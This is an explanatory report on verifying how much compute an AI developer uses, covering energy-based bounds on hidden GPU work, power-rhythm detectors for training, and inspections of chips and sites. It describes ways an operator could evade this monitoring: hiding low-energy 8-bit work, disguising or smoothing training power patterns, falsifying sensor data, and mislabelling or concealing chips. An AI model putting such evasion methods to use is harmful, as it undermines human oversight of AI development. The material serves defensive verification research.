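A chip's total energy use is its energy per operation times the number of operations, plus its overhead energy. A meter measures only the total. If an A100 uses 300 joules in one second, it could have performed 100 trillion 16-bit operations at 2.19 pJ each, with 81 joules of overhead, or 200 trillion at 1.10 pJ each, with 80 joules of overhead.

A moment-by-moment record of power doesn't solve this problem if the energy per operation and the overhead can change freely, because many combinations would still fit every point in the record. Real chips can't change that freely, and the researchers think a verifier who modelled how quickly power can change might learn more from the full record, but their calculation uses only the total.

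The verifier can still calculate the most energy that the declared work could honestly have used, and raise an alarm if the reading is higher. A low reading is no cause for alarm because hidden work can only increase energy use. The verifier could catch more hidden work by lowering the alarm threshold, but it would then accuse some honest operators whose work needed a lot of energy.

### The limit set by energy

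The energy calculation uses these quantities:

- C is the number of declared operations.
- C_max is the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared format.
- h = C ÷ C_max is the declared utilisation.
- r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could take.
- r_hidden is the least energy that each hidden operation could add.
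- ΔE is the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead energy over the period.

An honest run uses at most r_high × C plus the highest overhead. A run with hidden work uses at least r_low × C plus the lowest overhead, plus r_hidden for each hidden operation. The verifier has no reason for alarm as long as the run with hidden work uses no more energy than the honest maximum. Rearranging this condition gives:

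Hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] ÷ r_hidden

Dividing both sides by C_max turns the number of hidden operations into a share of the machine's capacity:

Hidden share ≤ s·h + b

s = (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

b = ΔE ÷ (r_hidden × C_max)

The term s·h comes from uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses. It grows with h because every declared operation adds to that uncertainty. The term b comes from uncertainty about the overhead and doesn't depend on how much work the operator declares.

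### The limit set by machine time

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. At peak speed, the declared work takes up a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. How many operations fit into that time depends on their number format. If γ is the peak speed in the hidden format divided by the peak speed in the declared format, then:

Hidden share ≤ (1 − h)·γ

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies:

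β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

As the declared utilisation rises, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. The bound is therefore highest where they are equal. Solving s·h + b = (1 − h)·γ gives:

h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

β = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

The operator chooses the utilisation, so the verifier has to plan for this maximum. A value of β given without a utilisation refers to this maximum. The formula holds if b is smaller than γ. If the overhead is so uncertain that b is larger than γ, the maximum is γ and occurs at a declared utilisation of zero.

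### The result for an A100

The researchers assumed that the operator declares 16-bit work and that the verifier can confirm the format. This assumption matters because energy per operation varies far more between formats than within one.

| Quantity | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|
| r_high, 16-bit | 2.19 pJ |
| r_low, 16-bit | 1.10 pJ |
| r_hidden, 8-bit | 0.51 pJ |
| Possible overhead power | 59.8 to 101.0 watts |
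| Peak speed, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 624 trillion operations per second |

The overhead range comes from the idle readings, widened by 5% at each end to allow for meter error.

To find r_hidden, the researchers measured how much energy extra work adds. In each ten-second test, the chip spent about 30% of the time on a fixed amount of 16-bit work, then did a varying amount of extra work and idled for the rest. The extra work was multiplying zeros, which takes the least energy, and it kept the chip busy for up to 48% of the test. Energy use rose almost perfectly linearly, by 0.53 pJ for each 8-bit operation and 0.77 pJ for each 16-bit operation. For the bound, they used the lower ends of the 95% confidence ranges, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, because underestimating the energy used by hidden work can only raise the bound.

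These values give:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion operations per second) ≈ 0.26
- γ = 624 ÷ 312 = 2

The bound is then 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, at a declared utilisation of 42%.

In one second at 42% utilisation, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations. In an honest run, these could use up to 287 joules, plus 101 joules of overhead, for a total of 388 joules. But the same operations might have used only 144 joules, with 60 joules of overhead. The remaining 184 joules could power about 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations, which the chip would have just enough time left to perform at peak speed.

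In that second, the chip could have performed at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations, so the hidden work amounts to 1.16 times its declared-format capacity. β can exceed 1 because the verifier measures capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip can run 8-bit operations twice as fast.

The table shows how the bound depends on the declared utilisation.

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Time limit | β(h) |
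|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Training usually achieves between 10% and 50% of peak speed, measured as hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), which includes recomputation. In that range, the bound is between about 0.5 and 1.16. It would be small if operators declared that their chips were almost fully used.

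Using published peak speeds also makes the bound higher than it would be in practice. In the researchers' tests, the A100 reached 247 trillion 16-bit or 308 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 8-bit computation was only 1.25 times as fast. With these speeds, β would be 0.91.

### How much work did the researchers actually hide?

The value of 1.16 is based on the assumption that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use the least possible energy in the same run. Nobody has shown that a chip can do this, so the researchers also tested how much hidden work a real run could contain.

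The experiment used pairs of ten-second runs on another A100, with both runs in a pair performing the same declared operations. In the honest run, these operations used a lot of energy and the chip then idled. In the other run, the declared operations used less energy, and undeclared 8-bit work made up the difference. The verifier accepted a run if its energy use was no more than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs.

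| Declared utilisation | Undeclared work in an accepted run | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 15% | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 | 0.72 |

At 10% utilisation, the two kinds of run used about 1,280 and 1,290 joules, a difference of less than 1%. The margin was narrower for the highest result, where the accepted run that used the most energy was below the alarm level by only 0.86% of the honest average.

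The largest amount of computation that could go unnoticed on this chip is therefore at least 0.41 and, under the researchers' assumptions, at most 1.16. The test couldn't reach the upper part of this range because the chip ran below its published peak speed. Above about 24% declared utilisation, the chip did not have enough time for all the undeclared work that the energy would have allowed. Counting only utilisations up to that point, the maximum is about 0.77, but a more efficient program could do more undeclared work than the one tested.

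The undeclared operations used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. The test therefore shows that many operations can go unnoticed, but not that a useful training run of the same size can go unnoticed. If each operation had needed 2.53 pJ, the lowest value the researchers measured for part of a real language model, the same energy would have supported only about 9% of the machine's capacity.

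### What would lower the bound?

A verifier can take more measurements to narrow the range of energy a computation might require, or make assumptions about what the operator would want to compute. The researchers calculated how much each step would help on the A100.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Only the power reading and the declared format | 1.16 | The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format |
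| Hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 0.66 | The operator has no use for 8-bit work |
| Re-execution without knowing the clock frequency | About 1 | The verifier can rerun the declared work |
| Re-execution with a known clock frequency | 0.34 | The energy cost on the verifier's hardware differs by about 0.05 pJ per operation |
| Also, hidden work is one of two measured kinds | 0.071 | No other hidden work is cheaper |
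| Also, overhead is that of a busy chip | 0.059 | The chip was busy throughout the period |

The 16-bit assumption is separate from the last two steps. If the verifier knows that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, each hidden operation takes 0.76 pJ instead of 0.51 pJ and γ falls from 2 to 1, which lowers β to 0.66. With re-execution at a known clock frequency as well, β would be 0.23. The researchers argue that an operator training a frontier model would very probably use 16-bit numbers, and that int8 isn't a practical format for this. Their argument is weaker for newer chips such as the H100, which can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

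Re-execution lowers the bound by measuring how much energy the declared work needs. In the matched runs, it would have distinguished the high-energy declared work from the low-energy declared work, leaving only the uncertainty from differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Guided by the 2–3% differences between A100s, the researchers assumed a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. β would be 0.29 to 0.32 at 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, and about 0.54 at 0.2 pJ, the difference they suggest for chips from different makers.

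These values apply only if the verifier knows the clock frequency of the operator's chips and where the chips keep their data. Otherwise, a different voltage on the operator's chips could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. An operation that takes 2.19 pJ when the verifier reruns it might have taken only 1.46 pJ on the operator's chip. That gap of 0.73 pJ is two thirds as wide as the original range, and the formula gives a β of 0.99, so re-execution helps very little without the clock frequency.

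Verifiers do not yet have a reliable way to observe the chip's clock frequency. The chip could report its own frequency, but the verifier would have to trust the chip. If the facility locked the frequency instead, the verifier would still have to confirm the lock. The researchers also suggest placing an antenna beside the rack, because circuits emit radio waves at their clock frequency.

*Kraken* (2026), a study of extracting a model's parameters from such emissions, shows some of the difficulties. The tests recorded an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, from 25 centimetres away and from 100 centimetres away through glass. The signal at the chip's core clock frequency was much weaker than the signal from its memory, and that frequency can change with the workload. An antenna in a data centre would also pick up many chips at once.

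The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful computation rather than multiplying zeros. The researchers measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, as it processed real text. They tested two versions with different proportions of 8-bit and 16-bit work. The version that used less energy still needed at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same unexplained energy could power only about a fifth as many operations. The researchers don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, since they measured a layer of a finished model and a training step might use more or less.

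This assumption would help even without re-execution. With an energy figure of 2.53 pJ for hidden computation and the original uncertainty about the declared work, the formula gives a β of about 0.4. That is probably more realistic for a verifier today than 0.071, although it still ignores the effect of an unknown clock frequency.

The final step narrows the overhead range. The lowest idle reading came from a cold chip, but a chip that works throughout the period can't be in that state. Using only readings taken with a program and its data loaded reduces the range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059. About 70% of what remains comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead with a trusted sensor at the site, only meter error would be left, and β would fall to 0.030. Without re-execution, narrowing the overhead range lowers the bound only from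 1.16 to 1.12.

### From one chip to a data centre

All these values are for the A100. Other chips support different formats and use different amounts of energy, so the formula needs different values for them. Even for the A100, 1.16 may be too low, because the researchers could not control the clock frequency. An operator who can control it might make the declared work vary more in its energy use, or reduce the energy the hidden work uses. However, with γ at 2, the bound cannot exceed 2.

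The measurements also came from a counter inside the chip. At an operator's site, a verifier would need an external meter, which would include conversion losses and perhaps cooling in its readings. These would widen the overhead range and raise the bound on hidden computation. Baker and colleagues expect smaller errors from measuring each chip separately, but this could require new hardware between thousands of chips and their power supplies.

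In a later experiment on a newer chip, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around a power cable of one H200. The probe missed the current that the chip drew through its slot in the computer, and it didn't measure voltage. The experiment tested whether the chip's work matched what was declared, so it doesn't provide a value of β for the H200.

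The bound has no version for a whole facility either. If all the chips were identical and used the same declared format, the verifier could add up their unexplained energy and free time, and the formula would keep the same form. But in a real data centre, chips share power and cooling equipment, and the operator can divide the declared work among different chips and formats.

Baker and colleagues give an example of how this division can cause errors. Suppose the reading from one server fits either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, while the reading from another fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator that performed 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could declare only 100 of A and 100 of B, hiding half of its work. The verifier could counter this by rejecting any combination of explanations if another combination would account for more of both tasks.

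Applying the A100's lowest bound to the example cluster is only illustrative, because nobody has measured β for H100s or for a cluster. At peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A share of 0.059 would be about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is four and a half times the European threshold and just under half the Californian one. At the same rate, the hidden work would reach the European threshold after about 20 days. The cluster could have no more than about 22,000 H100s if the hidden work were to stay below that threshold for the full 90 days.

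## Can the pattern of power use show that a cluster is training a model?

The total energy a cluster uses is not enough to determine what the computation was for. Suppose one cluster is training a model and draws 130 megawatts for 0.7 seconds of every second and 91 megawatts for the other 0.3. Another cluster answers users' questions and draws a steady 118.3 megawatts. Both use 118.3 megawatt-hours in an hour, but an observer could tell them apart with a meter that takes several readings per second.

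In 2026, researchers published three studies of detectors based on this idea. All three detectors worked well when nobody tried to disguise the training, but the researchers did not test any of them at a real data centre.

### Why training has a rhythm

In synchronous training, all the chips run the forward and backward pass at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes much less. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the large power swings this causes in jobs with tens of thousands of chips, because all the chips change their power draw together.

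*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power use falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it starts to communicate. The power use of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. With the same percentage drop, the power use of the chips in the 100,000-chip example cluster would swing by 56 megawatts with every step.

Ko and Zhu (2025), who modelled the effect of AI training on the electricity grid, assume a smaller drop of about 30%. The size of the drop probably depends on how the developer organises the run. Ardestani and colleagues attribute the swings at Meta to periods when communication does not overlap with computation, so a run with more overlap should have smaller swings.

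Power use has no comparable rhythm when a cluster serves users, because requests arrive at random times and the software adds texts to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. The power draw still fluctuates, sometimes strongly, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies, while those from training are concentrated around one, usually about one cycle per second, or 1 hertz (Hz).

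### Recognising training on individual chips

A single chip doesn't wait for others, so this rhythm is weak or absent. But a training step also has a phase that inference lacks, the optimiser update, in which the chip adjusts the model's parameters. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the step.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used this difference to recognise training on one NVIDIA H200. They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cable and took 10 million readings per second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers, scientific calculations and an idle chip.

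The classifier first identified whether a recording came from an AI model, then whether the model was training. It was right 97% of the time for language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings per second, so the very high sampling rate was largely unnecessary.

The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not token-by-token text generation, which is much of the work of serving users. Prompt processing closely resembles the forward pass of training, so it may be harder to distinguish from training than text generation is, but the experiment did not test this. When the researchers disguised training in four ways the classifier had not seen, it still detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth.

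In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' built-in sensors instead of a probe. They read nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock frequency. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop model to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

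Their classifier labeled 30-second periods correctly 98.2% of the time. When the researchers left one type of chip out of its training data, it was still at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary work with that chip.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 ways of running non-training work on an H100, and 35% of them performed about as many operations per byte as training does. A snapshot of the chip's activity would therefore not have been enough to identify training, so the classifier also uses changes over time, such as regular repetition in the power draw.

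Even a small error rate causes many false alarms at a large site. The classifier mistook other work for training in 3.06% of periods. At that rate, 100,000 chips that only served users would produce about 3,000 false alarms every 30 seconds. A verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm or look for many chips that appear to train at once, but many chips might also trigger false alarms at once, because the chips at one site often run the same program.

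For the hardest kinds of disguised training, accuracy fell to 43–87% when the classifier's training data had no examples of that kind. The approach also depends on accurate readings, which an operator who controls the chips' software could falsify. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future chips will have protected sensors and sign the data they send. A clamped probe avoids this problem, but the verifier has to install it and guard it against tampering.

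### Following a drifting rhythm at the facility meter

A single meter on a site's power supply would be simpler than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a detector for such a meter and tests it on simulated data.

The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because every chip waits for the slowest one. An overheated chip or a congested network connection can slow the whole run for seconds or hours, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency over several minutes can miss the training. The researchers instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method engineers developed to follow the sound of ships with sonar and physicists use to search for gravitational waves.

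The tracker works in four steps:

1. It divides a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It compares each value with the median for that frame and takes the logarithm of the ratio, which gives a contrast. A frequency that stands out has a high contrast.
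4. It finds the path through the frames with the highest total contrast, but subtracts one point whenever the path moves to a neighbouring frequency, and more for larger moves.

The final score is:

Score = (total contrast along the path − points for changes of frequency) ÷ number of frames

Suppose a rhythm has a contrast of 3 at 0.875 Hz in one frame and 3 at 0.9375 Hz in the next, and all other contrasts are zero. A path that follows the rhythm gets 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 points, or 2.5 per frame. A path that stays at 0.875 Hz gets 3 points, or 1.5 per frame. In a record without a rhythm, the highest contrasts appear at unrelated frequencies. A path that moved ten frequencies to reach the next peak would lose ten points, so no path scores well.

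There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths through the 36 frames, but the tracker does not have to check them all, because the best path to a given frequency must extend the best path to some frequency in the previous frame. The tracker therefore needs to store only 23 paths at a time.

In the simulation, one large job, either training or inference, used 90% of the power available for AI work, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of the five-minute records exceeded it when the large job was inference.

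| Typical drift of the rhythm | Viterbi tracker | Test for a fixed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% detected | 98% detected |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If the chips complete one cycle per second and the meter averages over a full second, each reading covers one high and one low phase, so the readings are all about the same. With such a meter, the tracker found only 32% of training runs. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover all the frequencies the tracker searches.

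A laboratory meter can easily meet this requirement, but existing monitoring may not. Ardestani and colleagues describe a system at Meta that records power at most once a second. A verifier would probably have to install its own meter.

### From five minutes to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that only served users. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results across periods. For each period, they multiplied a running total by 1 ÷ (2√p), where p is the share of simulated periods without a large training run that scored at least as high.

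An unremarkable period with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, while a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 1,000. Five periods in a row with p = 0.01, lasting 25 minutes in all, would be enough to trigger it. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms.

The test caught at least 87% of runs within a day, even against the most effective disguises the researchers found. In small-scale training, disguising a run took 93–267% more compute. At 93% more, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same cluster. The researchers measured this increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different for a frontier model.

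### Power smoothing for the grid

An operator may also have a legitimate reason to remove the rhythm, since large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. NVIDIA explains that power stations can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and that repeated swings could cause resonance, in which small oscillations reinforce each other.

Grid authorities have started to pressure operators. NERC (2026), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued a Level 3 alert about large computing loads and named AI training as an example. According to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, NERC plans to write standards that could take effect in 2027 if the federal energy regulator approves them. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also points to grid connection requirements that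 would limit how much a site's power draw can oscillate. If such rules become common, many honest operators will have to weaken the signal the tracker looks for.

Operators can smooth a cluster's power swings in several ways. NVIDIA's GB200 chips can limit how quickly their power rises or falls and keep it above a minimum level. Batteries or other storage can supply power when the cluster draws more and recharge when it draws less. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that spreads millisecond changes over 30 seconds or more. If it worked like a simple 30-second average, at most about 1% of a 1 Hz swing would reach the grid.

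Smoothing worked at full scale on Meta's 150-megawatt cluster. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that gives the chips meaningless calculations whenever their power use would otherwise drop. It completely removed the training pulses from the site's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%. A verifier with a meter outside this site might find no sign of training, even though the operator was not trying to hide anything.

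The extra calculations also affect the estimates in earlier sections. They use energy and perform operations but contribute nothing to the model, so a verifier who bases the estimate on the site's total energy would overestimate the compute used for training.

Kimpson and colleagues tested electrical equipment that suppresses a band of frequencies. When it removed 90–100% of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz, the tracker found only 45–63% of training runs. They did not simulate storage large enough to remove the rhythm altogether. If the smoothing comes from storage, they suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of training. Neither placement would help with Meta's software, because it steadies the chips' own power draw. The verifier would then have to inspect the software or use a different kind of evidence.

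### Mixed work and other regular loads

The power swings of several jobs at one site can also partly cancel out. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes deliberately delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds, so that one job draws high power while another draws low power.

In the simulations of mixed work by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker raised an alarm in every record, even when the largest training run used only a fifth of the power for AI work. However, smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest, and the tracker may sometimes have detected one of those instead.

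If the operator is allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, the tracker would detect that permitted training as well. Its score does not measure how many operations a run has used. The verifier has to estimate that number from total energy, and the bound in the previous section shows that this estimate leaves a wide margin for undeclared work.

Classifiers can mislabel other regular loads as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that had a regular cycle but trained no model, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a chip's power-management system switching back and forth. For this test, they used more elaborate classifiers that combined several measures, and each labelled at least 97% of the records from every load as training.

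Real inference can also use power in a regular pattern. An operator might test a model on a long list of questions, or reserve some servers for processing prompts, and repeat nearly the same computation for hours. A better meter cannot fully solve this problem, because a program could perform every calculation of a training step and then discard the new parameters. It would have the same power pattern as training but produce no model.

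Power-management cycles should matter less at a large site. Each chip's cycle runs independently, so the combined swing from N chips grows only with √N, while the swing from synchronous training grows with N. With 100,000 chips, the power-management swing is therefore about 316 times smaller relative to the training swing than it is on one chip.

For other sources, the verifier could record which frequencies a site's equipment produces when no training is running and treat alarms at those frequencies with caution. Gravitational-wave researchers keep similar lists of known disturbances. The verifier would need site access to make the list and would have to update it when the operator changed the equipment.

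### Training with a different rhythm

The tracker assumes that training is synchronous and that each cycle takes about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but neither assumption always holds. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a power record from a training job that cycles about once every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz). A 16-second frame would not contain one full cycle. The verifier could use longer frames to search for slower cycles, but the tracker would then respond less quickly to changes.

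In asynchronous training, the chips do not all wait for each other after every step, so their phases of high and low power use line up less closely. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one such run. One of their three classifiers detected the training in every record, but the other two detected it in only 59% and 47% of records. They say their method does not cover training that abandons synchronous steps altogether.

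### Has anyone tested reinforcement learning or a real facility?

None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning can take more chip time than the main training phase, and it can use most of the chips to generate text, as in Beam's case.

The chips that update the model might still have a recognisable rhythm, but the site's total power draw could look mostly like inference. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the generated text as part of training. Under that rule, a detector that labelled the generating chips as "inference" would be wrong, even though it described their immediate activity correctly.

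The studies also differ in how closely they resemble a real cluster:

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Probe on the chip's power cable | Sensors inside the chip | Meter for the whole site |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 20 in the main test |
| Length of each record | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Largest system tested | 1 chip | 8 chips in one server | Simulated site |

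The simulation is the only one of the three that represents a whole site, and its training part is better supported than its inference part. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's model, which is based on published measurements of AI chips and data centres. Ko and Zhu could not check it precisely against a large site because operators keep the data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part from descriptions of how serving software works and did not compare it with measured power. They made its fluctuations large so that training would be harder to recognise, but if real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%.

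Measurements on a single A100 could not fill this gap. The rhythm changed that chip's power draw by only about 0.4%, because it had no other chips to communicate with. The strongest evidence that the signature exists at full scale comes from operators such as Meta, who have to protect their electrical equipment from it. But they have not tested whether a detector could distinguish it from the site's other power use.

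### Are totals too coarse for an agreement between rivals?

Even a perfect detector would show only that training was taking place. Combined with an energy estimate, it might show roughly how much of a site's computation went to training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, argues that a model's total training operations and the share of compute used for training are too coarse to expose secret violations.

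The objection depends on what the states agree to. The draft's examples include rules that developers may deploy only approved AI systems, that a model's reasoning must stay readable, and that nobody may use AI for covert influence campaigns. An approved model writing propaganda can use the same chips, number of operations and pattern of power as one helping a student with an essay.

The draft therefore proposes recording evidence of every computation. Devices on the network cables would calculate a digital fingerprint of all data passing through, without revealing the data. The verifier could later pick random samples, and the operator would have to provide the original data for checking in a secure facility. This could show which model ran and what it did, but it would require new equipment, guards and inspections in every data centre.

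Rahman and Tajdari respond to a similar concern by treating their detector as one of several layers of verification. They cite the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, and argue that an operator would have to evade all of them at once. In their tests on a desktop computer, an external meter recorded extra power use in the rest of the machine that the chip's sensors did not show. If one method misses 13% of violations and a second, independent method misses 20%, only 2.6% of violations will escape both.

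That calculation is too optimistic if the same evasion technique can defeat both methods. Software that smooths the chips' power use would affect readings from a rack meter and a meter at the site's entrance equally, but it would not change the number of chips an inspector counts. A second method is therefore most useful if it measures something other than power.

More layers also produce more false alarms. The working draft warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It recommends that both sides agree in advance on a procedure in which the operator gradually discloses more until both sides know the cause. A power meter would suit the first stage because it is relatively cheap and reveals little about the operator's models. The objection is also weaker for an agreement that limits the amount of training, since the verifier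 then needs to know the total. A power reading would be almost no help with a rule about how people use an approved model.

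## What if chips, power or whole sites are left out of the declaration?

Every estimate so far assumes that the operator declared all of its hardware and that the meter recorded all of its power. If either assumption is false, the formulas still give a plausible number, but it is usually too low. The table shows which part of the estimate each omission affects.

| Omission | What it falsifies | Effect on the estimate | Checks |
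|---|---|---|---|
| Chips faster than the list states | Peak speed | Capacity too low | Inspection, power reading |
| Undeclared chips on a declared site | Number of chips | Capacity too low | Chip counts, review of the building, power reading |
| Chips declared idle but in use | Share of chips in use | Computation too low | Timed tests, power reading |
| Power that bypasses the meter | IT power | Capacity and computation too low | Second meter, cooling, chip counts |
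| Declared work that ran elsewhere | Chip time left over for other work | Undeclared computation too low | Accounting across all sites |
| An undeclared site | The total for the operator or country | Too low by the whole site | Chip records, satellite images, informants |

An operator could also break the overall limit by combining two violations that are each too small to break it alone. As a buffer against this, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who checks declared and undeclared clusters separately could apply half of the limit to each.

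### Chips that don't match their description

Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster declares its H100s as A100s. The verifier would use a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second instead of 989 trillion, and so calculate 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations for the 90 days instead of 3.1 × 10²⁶. A run three times the Californian threshold would seem to fall just below it.

A power reading would expose H100s declared as A100s if the chips were busy. With the same allowance for the rest of the server, 100,000 A100s have a rated power of about 73 megawatts, compared with nearly 130 megawatts for the same number of H100s. At low load, however, the H100s could draw less than 73 megawatts, and then only an inspection would show which chips were installed. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI chips carry unique identifiers, which inspectors would compare with the declared inventory, and that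 inspectors also look for signs of tampering. The identifiers have to be hard to fake, because otherwise an operator could label H100s as A100s.

The opposite error, such as listing H100s when the site contains A100s, makes the estimate too high. The verifier should still ask where the H100s went.

### Chips that aren't on the list

A site can draw less power than its declared chips' rated total and still contain undeclared chips, because even busy servers draw less than their rating. In the example cluster, the gap between rated and actual draw could be about 30 megawatts, enough to run about 31,000 more H100s at the same rate as the declared ones.

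Counting the chips is more direct, and inspectors don't have to check every one. If they pick chips at random from the list and ask to see them, then:

Chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

Inspectors can't find undeclared chips by sampling from the declared list, because those chips aren't on it. They have to open servers at random places in the building and check whether the chips inside are listed. If 5% of the installed chips are undeclared, checking 59 random chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling from the list is useful for detecting listed chips that are missing from the building. If 2% are missing, a sample of 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

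This assumes that inspectors can reach every place where chips might be. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. Its inspectors verify a facility's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping. In a data centre, the electrical and cooling plans would probably be as useful as the floor plan, because a room full of AI chips needs a lot of power and cooling.

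A count is valid only on the day of the inspection. Scher and Thiergart would therefore have inspectors install cameras after the first count, mainly to check that declared chips stay in place. They consider this approach ready to use immediately if the operator's government lets inspectors in. Wasil and colleagues describe two precedents. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year in each country, in which inspectors counted specific weapons. The IAEA uses numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material. A similar seal on a server rack could save inspectors from recounting its chips on every visit.

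### Are the idle chips really idle?

An operator may say that its declared output is low because some of its chips were idle or had plenty of spare capacity. A verifier can test this by giving the chips an unannounced task and timing the answer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried four such tests on two NVIDIA chips, the H100 and the older, smaller T4. They assumed that neither the chip's usage counters nor the computer around it could be trusted.

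Three of the tests measure how much computing power is free:

- In a hash puzzle, the chip tries many inputs until a scrambling function gives a result below a set value. Solving times vary randomly, so the verifier has to average many rounds.
- In a sequential puzzle, the chip squares a very large number again and again. Each step needs the result of the last, so the time is much more predictable.
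- In a matrix puzzle, the chip multiplies large matrices on its Tensor Cores.

The puzzle answers arrive later if another program is using the same parts of the chip. When language models ran alongside the hash puzzle on the T4, a model with 7 billion parameters delayed the answers more than one with 1.1 billion. The matrix puzzle, which is probably the most relevant to training, showed the same pattern on the H100. Multiplying two of its 32,768 × 32,768 matrices takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, or at least 0.07 seconds at the H100's peak dense 16-bit rate.

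The fourth test measures whether the chip's memory is free:

1. The verifier has the chip store a large block of random data in its own memory.
2. At a random moment, the verifier sends a new random number.
3. The chip combines this number with the stored data in a calculation that reads the block in an unpredictable order.
4. The verifier checks both the answer and the time it took.

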